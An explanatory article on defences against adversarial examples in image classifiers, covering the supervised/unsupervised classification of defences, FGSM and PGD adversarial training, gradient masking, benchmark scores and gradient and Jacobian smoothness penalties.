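# Supervised and unsupervised defences against adversarial examples: training on known perturbations, smoothing decision boundaries and removing nuisance variables

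## What makes a defence supervised or unsupervised?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Researchers have studied the problem in neural networks since 2013 and have proposed many defences. In a supervised defence, the designer trains the model on inputs that contain the kind of change an attacker will probably make. In an unsupervised defence, the designer uses no attack examples, and training instead penalises sharp changes in the model's output or removes variation in the input that doesn't affect the correct answer. The term "supervised" causes a good deal of confusion because it refers here to the attack, whereas in most of machine learning it refers to class labels, the correct answers that accompany the training data.

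The distinction matters because no designer can list every attack in advance. A model trained on known perturbations may learn to resist only those. A model that responds smoothly to any small change, or that ignores irrelevant variation, might in principle also resist unanticipated changes.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet's classification changed from "panda" to "gibbon". The pattern changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

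Goodfellow and colleagues explained how small changes to an input can greatly change the output by starting with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an attacker moves every input number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sum grows by εmn, so the effect increases with n even though no single input number changes by more than ε. For a small colour image of 3,072 numbers, with ε at 0.03 and an average weight size of 0.1, the sum grows by about 9. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

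Any claim that a model is robust needs a limit on what the attacker may do. The perturbation set is the set of all changes to an input that a given attacker may make. Most research defines it with a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a budget, written ε, which is the largest size the attacker may use. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values.
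- ℓ2 is the straight-line length of the change.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255 (about 0.03) gives a change of size 0.03 in ℓ∞, 1.7 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a change of size 1 in all three. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ is standard for CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour images in ten classes.

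Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Authors disagree on whether white-box knowledge includes the defence, so the separate term "adaptive attack" is useful for an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Most white-box attacks follow the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the input, which shows the small changes that increase the loss most. Some defences make this gradient useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This effect, known as gradient masking, can make a weak defence look strong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified three types of gradient masking that appear to defeat attacks built on repeated gradient steps, and developed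 attacks that overcome each type.

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) cites a well-known model, trained on adversarial examples, that classified 87% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 46% under attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Such a figure is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because nobody can test every allowed perturbation and a better attack might find more errors.

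### Where the two labels come from

The division of defences into supervised and unsupervised goes back to *CuRTAIL* (2017), in which Bita Darvish Rouhani, Mohammad Samragh, Tara Javidi and Farinaz Koushanfar of the University of California San Diego sorted existing defences under the two headings. They renamed the paper *DeepFense* in August 2018 and repeated the division in a magazine article, *Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*.

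In their account, supervised strategies add noisy inputs or adversarial examples to the training data. For noisy inputs, they cited Gu and Rigazio (2014), *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. For adversarial examples, they cited Szegedy and colleagues, who had first described the problem in neural networks, Goodfellow and colleagues, and Shaham and colleagues.

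Unsupervised strategies smooth the decision boundaries, the surfaces in input space where the model's answer switches from one class to another. One way is to add a smoothness penalty to the training loss. The group's example was virtual adversarial training, which makes predictions stable around each training input. Another way is to compress the network by removing nuisance variables. The group's example of this was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first.

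A drawing in the magazine article illustrates the group's idea of a nuisance variable. Points of two classes lie on a plane, and one coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. The other adds no useful information, but including it allows many boundaries to separate the training points perfectly, some of them steeply tilted. An attacker can push a point along this irrelevant coordinate, into a region with little or no training data, until it crosses a tilted boundary. Removing the coordinate prevents this attack.

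The group criticised supervised defences for fitting particular perturbation patterns and only partly stopping adversarial examples that follow another pattern. They also criticised unsupervised defences for relying on the assumption that adversarial examples arise because decision boundaries are piecewise linear, and wrote that an attacker can get past a smoothed boundary with a "slightly higher perturbation".

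Both complaints are plausible, but the group cited thin evidence for them. Against supervised defences, they cited Gu and Rigazio, who worked with handwritten digits and a single attack procedure. One result in that paper supports the complaint. Training a network with random noise gave little protection against a deliberate attack, raising the average distortion an attacker needed only from 0.087 to between 0.095 and 0.099. Another result counts against it. Gu and Rigazio trained a denoising network on random noise alone, with no adversarial examples, and used it to clean adversarial examples before classification. Error rates on those examples fell from close to 100% to between 5% and 12%. The denoising network failed when the attacker treated it and the classifier as a single network and attacked the pair, but that shows a weakness against an attacker who knows the defence rather than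 against an unfamiliar pattern.

The objection to unsupervised defences was "different perturbations" in one version of the paper, adaptive attacks in the DeepFense version, and a slightly larger perturbation in the magazine article. These are separate threats, and a defence can withstand one and fail against another. All three texts cite the same short paper by Carlini and Wagner, which is about defensive distillation, and none of the three passages cites a test of a smoothness penalty.

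The labels were loose from the start. In the introduction to the December 2017 version of *CuRTAIL*, Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues sorted defences into three classes (denoising, training on adversarial examples, and distillation) without using either label, and described distillation as moving the model to a "smoother gradient space". Later versions treat distillation as the removal of nuisance variables and list smoothing separately. The San Diego group classed Gu and Rigazio's work as supervised because of its experiments with noise, although the defence they proposed is a smoothness penalty. One of the two works the group cites for smoothness penalties is a paper by Carlini and Wagner that it uses elsewhere as the source of an attack. The group also attributed to unsupervised defences the assumption that linearity causes adversarial examples, but it classed the paper that argued most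 directly for this, by Goodfellow and colleagues, as supervised.

It is also unclear whether random noise and adversarial examples belong under one heading. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random noise of the same size as the attack gave almost no protection, whereas training on adversarial examples gave a good deal. Random noise pushes in no particular direction on average, so much of it has no effect on the model's output.

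The classification is loose partly because the group set it out in short surveys of related work while presenting their own defence, a set of detectors that flag inputs from regions where training data is sparse. They called this defence unsupervised because its training included no adversarial examples, and they expected it to work against many kinds of attack for that reason. The classification is therefore part of their case for the defence. Even their own defence fits the label imperfectly. The detectors' training loss uses the correct class labels, so it is supervised in the ordinary sense. The DeepFense version also weights each detector by a reliability score, which the group estimated on adversarial examples they had generated with several attack algorithms.

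A defence can be classed as supervised if its training procedure includes inputs that imitate an attack. By this test, training on adversarial examples is clearly supervised and penalising the size of the gradient is clearly unsupervised. Virtual adversarial training is harder to classify. The San Diego group counted it as unsupervised, but it computes an adversarial change to each training input, and *Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Visual Learning* (2022) names it as the first representative method of semi-supervised learning to do so.

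### Other meanings of the same words

Other work on adversarial examples often uses "unsupervised" in its ordinary sense, to mean without class labels. Uesato and colleagues used it this way in naming their unsupervised adversarial training. In one variant, they trained an ordinary classifier on a small labelled set, used it to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and then trained a second model on adversarial versions of the unlabelled images with the guessed labels. Starting from 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, their method reached a robust accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 32.5% for methods that used only the labelled images. A model with true labels for all the images reached 55.5%, only 1.4 percentage points more. Despite its name, the method is a supervised defence by the San Diego group's test, because it generated adversarial images at every step of training.

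The terms also apply to detectors, which leave the classifier alone and try to recognise adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes supervised detectors as those that learn from both natural and adversarial examples, and unsupervised detectors as those that learn from natural examples alone. This is close to the San Diego meaning, and the group's own defence is a detector. But a smoothness penalty changes the classifier itself, while a detector leaves it as exposed as before to any attack the detector misses. The paper also warns that researchers have generally trained and tested supervised detectors on attack examples from the same fixed algorithm. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that the detector will catch other attacks.

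Some surveys don't use the terms "supervised" and "unsupervised". *Generalized adversarial defense against unseen attacks* divides defences into those that rely on the training mechanism and those that rely on the structure of the model. Adversarial training and a smoothness penalty would then fall in the same group, which is reasonable because both change how the model learns without changing its architecture.

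### Four degrees of "unseen"

Claims for and against both classes of defence depend on how well the defences perform against unseen attacks, meaning attacks that nobody used to design or train the defence. An attack can be unseen in at least four ways, some of which test a defence more severely than others.

The mildest degree of novelty is a new algorithm that searches the same perturbation set. The attacker keeps to the norm and budget the designer allowed for but searches more skilfully for harmful changes. Uesato and colleagues tested their models mainly with a 20-step gradient attack, for comparison with earlier work, but switched to a much stronger attack within the same ℓ∞ set for their best results. A model that resisted every change in the set would keep its score under any algorithm, so a drop in score means the earlier attack missed some adversarial examples, often because of gradient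 masking. An adaptive attack that respects the original norm and budget also belongs here, so even this degree of novelty can break a defence. Detectors are vulnerable even to attackers with no inside knowledge. Granese and colleagues report earlier work that attacked each image with several known algorithms and loss functions and counted the detector as successful only if it caught every attack. The leading detectors did much worse under this test.

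Giving the attacker a larger budget can only lower true robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, because every change within the old budget is still available. Accuracy must eventually collapse as the budget grows. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then tell the images apart. Gu and Rigazio sensibly argue that an attacker can always find some noise that fools the model, and that the useful question is how much noise it takes. On this view, the complaint that a larger perturbation crosses a smoothed boundary applies to every defence. It matters only if the perturbation needs to be just slightly larger and other defences can withstand more.

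An attacker who switches to a different norm can make changes that the designer never considered at any budget. A model that resists every change of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ also resists every change of up to 8/255 in ℓ2, because no single pixel value can move by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole change. But 8/255 is a tiny ℓ2 budget, so the model may still fail against an attacker who flips only a handful of pixels from black to white.

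Published tests often mix attacks that use a new norm with attacks that only use a new algorithm, which is the mildest kind of novelty. The San Diego group offered results against five attack algorithms as evidence that their defence generalises. Rouhani and colleagues describe one of these attacks as limiting the largest change to any pixel value, another as limiting the share of pixels that may change, and two more as minimising ℓ2 length. Success against these attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the defence copes with new norms or only with new algorithms.

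The last group consists of changes that no norm describes well. Shifting a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel flips every pixel along an edge between black and white. The ℓ∞ size of that change is 1, the maximum possible, but a person would barely notice it. Small rotations have a similar effect, and Granese and colleagues list an attack that uses only small translations and rotations. Fog, rain and changes of colour also alter many pixels by large amounts without changing the picture's content. A budget in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is of little use for such changes, because one large enough to include the shifted stripes would also let the attacker replace the picture altogether.

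People in computer vision usually use "nuisance variation" to mean changes of this kind. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) gives illumination, vantage point and visibility as examples, and notes that they often cause the largest perturbations in image data. The San Diego group used the term more broadly, for any direction in the input that does not help separate the classes. A defence could remove nuisance variables in their sense, by discarding faint patterns that carry no information, and still fail when the lighting changes.

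## How does training on known perturbations work?

The simplest supervised defence adds random noise to the training images, while the most effective one generates new adversarial examples against the model at every training step and trains the model on them. These methods differ mainly in how thoroughly they search for changes that fool the model, and a more thorough search needs more computation.

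### Random noise and denoising networks

Training on random noise means adding a random change to each training image and keeping the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this gives almost no protection against adversarial examples on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, meaning that each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then trained the same kind of network on noise of the same size. Its error rate on adversarial digits was 86.2% when the training noise moved every pixel up or down by the full budget, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount within the budget.

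Gu and Rigazio also tried corrupting images when classifying them. They assumed that a model goes wrong only in small pockets of input space, so a small random change would move an adversarial example out of one. With a convolutional network, a wide blur cut the error rate on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8% but raised the rate on clean digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Random noise in the input and hidden layers corrected more than 35% of the adversarial digits, with a similar rise in errors on clean ones. They concluded that the pockets are fairly large and that a small random change often leaves the input inside one.

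Cleaning the images with a second network worked much better. Gu and Rigazio trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave clean digits alone. They tested them on adversarial digits made with the same procedure against four classifiers. Error rates fell from about 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when the autoencoder had learned from adversarial examples made for a different classifier. A denoising network they trained only on random noise did almost as well, so adversarial noise seems to have a simple structure.

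Like the denoising network, the autoencoders were vulnerable to an attacker who treats the cleaning network and the classifier as a single network. Gu and Rigazio needed an average distortion of 0.038 to 0.051 to fool the combined network, compared with 0.084 to 0.098 for the classifiers alone, so the defended system was easier to fool than the undefended one. They suggested that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct digits without learning which details matter to the classifier, and so adds weaknesses of its own. They recommended training the whole system together to resist small changes.

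### Training on one-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear explanation of adversarial examples into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It treats the loss near a given image as linear, with the input gradient g in place of the weights. The change δ therefore moves every pixel by the full budget ε, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient:

δ = ε · sign(g)

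The attacker needs only one gradient calculation. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the formula gives the worst allowed change exactly. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the formula only approximates it.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model on the average of its loss on each clean image and its loss on the FGSM version of that image. They generated new FGSM examples against the current model at every training step. On MNIST, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% under FGSM and from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean digits.

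In these results, adversarial examples made for the original network fooled the newly trained one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the trained network itself. This may be a sign of a problem, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who works from a different model. The gap is small, but it suggests that the trained network's own gradient had become a poor guide for an attacker.

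One-step training failed in two ways when researchers scaled it up and tested it with stronger attacks. The first failure appeared when Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, moved from digits to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. After training on FGSM examples, their network classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones, although an attack ought to make images harder to classify. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the loss, and its single gradient step alters the image in a simple, predictable way. A network can learn to recognise the alteration and read the label from it, so its accuracy on FGSM images partly measures how well it recognises FGSM.

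Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, for example when it pushed the image towards the class the model rated least likely. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this, reporting the same effect in attacks built without true labels. It attributes the effect to one-step training in general, because after such training a small step along the sign of the gradient can lower the loss. If that is right, changing the label in the attack doesn't fully solve the problem, and scores on one-step attacks are unreliable whichever label the attack uses.

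Kurakin and colleagues also found that training on one-step attacks can give almost no protection against attacks that take many small steps. They trained with a version of the one-step attack that does not need the correct label, and drew the budget at random for each image because a network trained with one fixed budget became robust only to that budget. At a budget of 8/255, the trained network classified 74.5% of one-step adversarial images correctly, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. When they applied the same attack in many small steps, keeping the norm and budget and therefore the set of allowed perturbations the same, the trained network's accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary one.

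In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used the term "catastrophic overfitting" for a related failure, in which a model resists the one-step attack it was trained on but has no resistance to a multi-step attack. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several versions of FGSM and tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps. The test used 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

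| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

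Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since the two networks that failed completely have clean accuracies as high as those of the other networks. A designer who tested only with FGSM would also miss it.

One-step training can fail in this way because it checks the loss on only one altered version of each image. A network can get a low loss on that version by bending its loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image points towards a harmless change, while harmful changes remain within the budget. This is gradient masking, caused here by the training procedure itself. A random start varies where the attack computes the gradient. But with a step of 16/255, twice the budget, every pixel again ends up at the edge of the allowed range wherever it started, and the collapse returns.

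*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation for the benefit of a random start. On average, a random start makes the final perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over short distances. This fits the failure at large step sizes and a result at a larger budget of 16/255, where training on FGSM with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD and training on 10-step PGD reached 30.65%.

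A random start often delays the collapse without preventing it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the collapse came at about the 70th pass through the training data instead of the 20th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found a collapse after about 15,000 batches of images. When the researchers removed the random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began, the network repeatedly recovered. Most of the training can therefore use an attack that needs little computation, provided that a stronger one replaces it when the network starts to overfit to it.

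### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Madry and colleagues (2017) made PGD the basis of adversarial training, and their defence remains the model for most later work. Wong and colleagues write its objective as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

Here f is the network, θ its weights, xᵢ a training image, yᵢ the correct label and ℓ the loss. Δ is the perturbation set, for example all changes of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞. For each image, the inner part finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part looks for weights that keep the total of these worst losses low. Ordinary training is the special case in which Δ contains only the zero change.

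Finding the true maximum in a deep network is generally impractical, so PGD approximates it. For each batch of training images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a change δ of zero, or a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered image x + δ.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set. In ℓ∞, this means cutting any pixel change larger than ε back to ε.
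5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Update the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and go on to the next batch.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten attack steps, a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, which are common settings for CIFAR-10. The table below works through one such step on an invented image of three pixels. Pixel values here run from 0 to 255, so the step size is 2 and the budget is 8. Earlier steps have already changed the first two pixels.

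| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| Change so far | +7 | −3 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.004 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Change after a step of 2 | +9 | −5 | +2 |
| Change after projection | +8 | −5 | +2 |
| New value | 128 | 35 | 202 |

The third pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is 225 times smaller. An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so moving a pixel with a small gradient doesn't reduce how far the attacker can move the others. Projection changes only the first pixel, because the step had moved it one unit past the budget.

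At the next step, the attack computes a new gradient at the new image. This lets it follow curves in the loss surface around the clean image, so curvature that the network has developed there is less likely to make the attack fail. Using several random starting points makes the search more thorough. The loss it finds may still be lower than the true worst case, so training this way does not prove that the network resists every change in the set.

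The case for PGD training is empirical. By 2020, as Wong and colleagues noted, stronger attacks had defeated many other defences, but PGD training still held up in tests. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, still describe adversarial training as the dominant approach. Many current versions use a loss called TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss on clean images with a penalty when predictions on clean and attacked images differ.

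### What adversarial training costs

Every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so the computation needed for training grows with the number of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a 10-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives a factor of ten. The extra computation held back early work on large images. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues used 50 machines to train on multi-step examples from ImageNet and saw no benefit. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) scaled PGD training to ImageNet with 53 machines, each with its own graphics processor.

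Better engineering has reduced the training time. Madry and colleagues needed about 80 hours to train their CIFAR-10 network. Wong and colleagues trained a different network with PGD in 69 minutes by using lower-precision arithmetic and a faster learning schedule. Their FGSM method with a random start took 12 minutes. With the same speed-ups, its robustness was more than four percentage points lower than PGD's, although they described it as just as effective.

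A designer can also start from a pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 such networks on six image-classification tasks. When the budget for further training was small, networks pretrained with adversarial training were the best starting point.

Adversarial training also needs far more data than ordinary training. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists two versions of the same architecture from a 2020 paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. On CIFAR-10, the version trained without extra images reached a robust accuracy of 57.14%, and the version trained with them reached 65.87%. Later entries use image generators to make the extra data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic ones.

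Clean accuracy usually falls as well. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images. In earlier work, the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues became more accurate on clean digits, and Kurakin and colleagues lost only about 0.8 percentage points on ImageNet. But that ImageNet network had almost no resistance to multi-step attacks, so its small loss is weak evidence of how much accuracy a robust network would lose. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training constrains the network. A constraint can help on a small dataset, where a network tends to memorise its training images, but on a large one it can stop the network from fitting the data well enough.

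A less familiar drawback of adversarial training is that it can make a network's confidence a worse guide to its errors. Some systems refer uncertain cases to a person, which works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Sournac and colleagues tested a range of adversarial training methods and found that several raised robust accuracy but made confidence less useful for detecting errors. They were presenting their own remedy, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but there were signs of it in the first experiments. When the adversarially trained MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified an adversarial digit, its average confidence was 81.4%.

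### Current scores and the ceiling

RobustBench tests defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. On 2 April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 entry for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 was a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The original network by Madry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Robust accuracy has risen by about 30 percentage points since 2018, but the best network still fails on more than a quarter of test images under changes that people mostly do not notice.

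The second-placed entry shows that AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It adds MeanSparse, an operation that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, to the first-placed network. This version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced its score to 73.10%, below that of the original network. No entry on the list dates from after 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting results.

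ImageNet scores use a smaller budget of 4/255, so they are not directly comparable. In July 2026, ImageNet networks on *VanillaBench* had robust accuracies between 26% and 64%. The upper figure is uncertain because the top CIFAR-10 score on *VanillaBench* is also 64%, well below RobustBench's 73.71%. A best ImageNet score in the low sixties is plausible, though, since the record in mid-2024 was just under 60%.

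Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation alone would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images, using image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss L that depends on the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains however large they become. Better synthetic images lower E, so B and E both depend on image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues found from the fitted formula that earlier researchers had divided their computation badly between network size and data. With a better division, they matched the previous record using 20% less training computation, then beat it by about three percentage points using more computation.

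The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Their best network used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve by about nine orders of magnitude. They also fitted the curve to only one family of network architectures and one style of training, and a better algorithm might follow a different curve. They conclude that progress now depends more on better algorithms and architectures than on scale.

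People don't reach 100% on this test either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated human accuracy at about 90%. In roughly a tenth of cases, the altered image no longer looked like its original class. One picture of a horse had changed enough that people disagreed with the label. A network that gives a different answer for such an image has arguably made no mistake, but the benchmark marks the answer wrong. The study was too small to give a precise figure for human accuracy. If the estimate is roughly right, the best network trails people by about 16 percentage points at this budget, and the other 10 points of its shortfall from 100% come from how the benchmark defines an allowed change.

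## How does a penalty in the loss smooth a decision boundary?

Instead of training on altered images, a designer can add a smoothness penalty to the ordinary training loss, so that an attacker has to move further to reach a different answer. A weight λ on the penalty sets how much clean accuracy to risk for smoothness. Penalties act on four different quantities:

- The input gradient is the slope of the loss at a training image.
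- The Jacobian of the logits is a table of slopes. Logits are the scores a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities, and the table shows how fast each score changes with each input number.
- The curvature of the loss is the rate at which the input gradient itself changes.
- The Lipschitz constant of a layer is an upper bound on how much the layer's output can change per unit of change in its input.

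### How smoothness limits an attacker

A classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by g, and the lead has Lipschitz constant K, so that an input change of length d can alter it by at most Kd. After a change δ, the lead is at least

g − K‖δ‖

This stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g/K, so no change shorter than g/K can put the runner-up ahead. If K also bounds how fast the lead over every other class can change, no change that short can flip the prediction, because the other classes start further behind.

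With g = 3 and K = 6, the bound is 0.5. A change of length 0.4 can reduce the lead by at most 2.4, which leaves at least 0.6. A change of length 0.5 could reduce the lead to zero, but only if it falls at its maximum rate the whole way. The nearest adversarial example may therefore be much further away than 0.5.

The bound depends only on the ratio of g to K, so it stays at 0.5 if every logit is multiplied by ten, giving g = 30 and K = 60. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.5 is a modest ℓ2 length. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can make changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7. To rule those out with a lead of 3, K would have to be below about 1.7.

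K must bound the slope everywhere between the clean image and the altered one, but most penalties measure slopes only at the training images. For example, if the input is a single number, the lead could be 3 at a training point, stay flat for a distance of 0.05, and then fall at a rate of 60. The slope at the training point is zero, so the penalty there is also zero, but a change of 0.1 reduces the lead to zero. The true K is 60, so g/K guarantees the prediction only for changes smaller than 0.05. At a test image, even the slope at the image itself may be large, because training never applied the penalty there.

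This example is a case of gradient masking, because the gradient at the flat point gives an attacker no information. Training with a penalty can therefore produce a network that is smooth throughout the perturbation set or one that is flat only at the training images, and the two can be distinguished only by testing them with strong attacks.

### Penalising the input gradient

The oldest of these penalties dates from 1992, when Drucker and Le Cun proposed "double backpropagation" to help networks generalise. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence against adversarial examples. The training objective is

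loss(x, y) + λ ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖₂²

where ∇ₓ means the derivative with respect to the input. One backward pass through the network gives the input gradient. Training then differentiates the squared length of that gradient with respect to the weights, which requires second derivatives. In the experiments of Ross and Doshi-Velez, this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training with FGSM roughly tripled it.

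The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters (notMNIST). The penalised networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 used in training, but the penalty generally did better at larger budgets. The penalty gave much less protection against an attacker with access to the penalised network. On SVHN, the best defence against such an attacker combined the penalty with adversarial training.

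FGSM is a weak test, since some networks that resisted it completely scored 0% under PGD. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ by measuring accuracy on FGSM examples made for another network, so attack examples influenced the design even though the training data contained none.

Ross and Doshi-Velez showed 11 people digits altered by an attack that changes a few pixels at a time until the network reads the digit as a chosen wrong one. People agreed with the wrong reading in 16.4% of cases for the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. Fooling the penalised network apparently required making the image look more like the other digit, as we would expect for a smoother network. With so few people, though, the difference could be partly chance.

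### Penalising the Jacobian of the logits

A network can have a small loss gradient for the wrong reason. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the slopes of the logits:

∇ₓ loss = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) ∇ₓ zₖ

Here zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is its probability, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, every weight in this sum has a magnitude of at most 0.001. The loss gradient is then tiny even if the logits are steep, so training can lower the penalty by making the network more confident.

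Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the slopes of the logits themselves:

loss + λ √( Σ (∂zₖ/∂x_d)² )

The sum runs over every training image, every class k and every input number x_d. Confidence no longer affects the size of the penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes justified it with a local version of the g/K bound, in which the shortest ℓ2 change that fools the network is approximately at least

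g / (√2 ‖J(x)‖)

where ‖J(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian at x. The formula treats the logits as straight lines from the image to the decision boundary, so it is an estimate and not a guarantee.

They first trained the network normally to high accuracy, then continued training with the penalty added. By their count, the penalty adds one backpropagation step per iteration. But the Jacobian has a row for every class, so computing it exactly takes ten gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

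The main test used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface and steps towards it. It measured the average length of the change DeepFool needed to alter the network's prediction, as a share of the length of the image. On CIFAR-10, this share was 1.21% for an ordinary convolutional network, 1.23% after adversarial training, 1.43% with a penalty on the loss gradient and 3.42% with the Jacobian penalty. Combining the Jacobian penalty with adversarial training raised it to 6.03%. Clean accuracy was between 88% and 90% for the networks with a published figure. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty raised the share from 20.7% to 34.2%.

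These results probably overstate the protection, because DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds and a better search might find a closer one. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) ran DeepFool with a fixed budget on four kinds of defended CIFAR-10 network. The networks kept between 59% and 66% accuracy under DeepFool, but only between 45% and 53% under the study's strongest attack. The adversarial training in Jakubovitz and Giryes's comparison was also easy to beat, because it was an early form that gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10.

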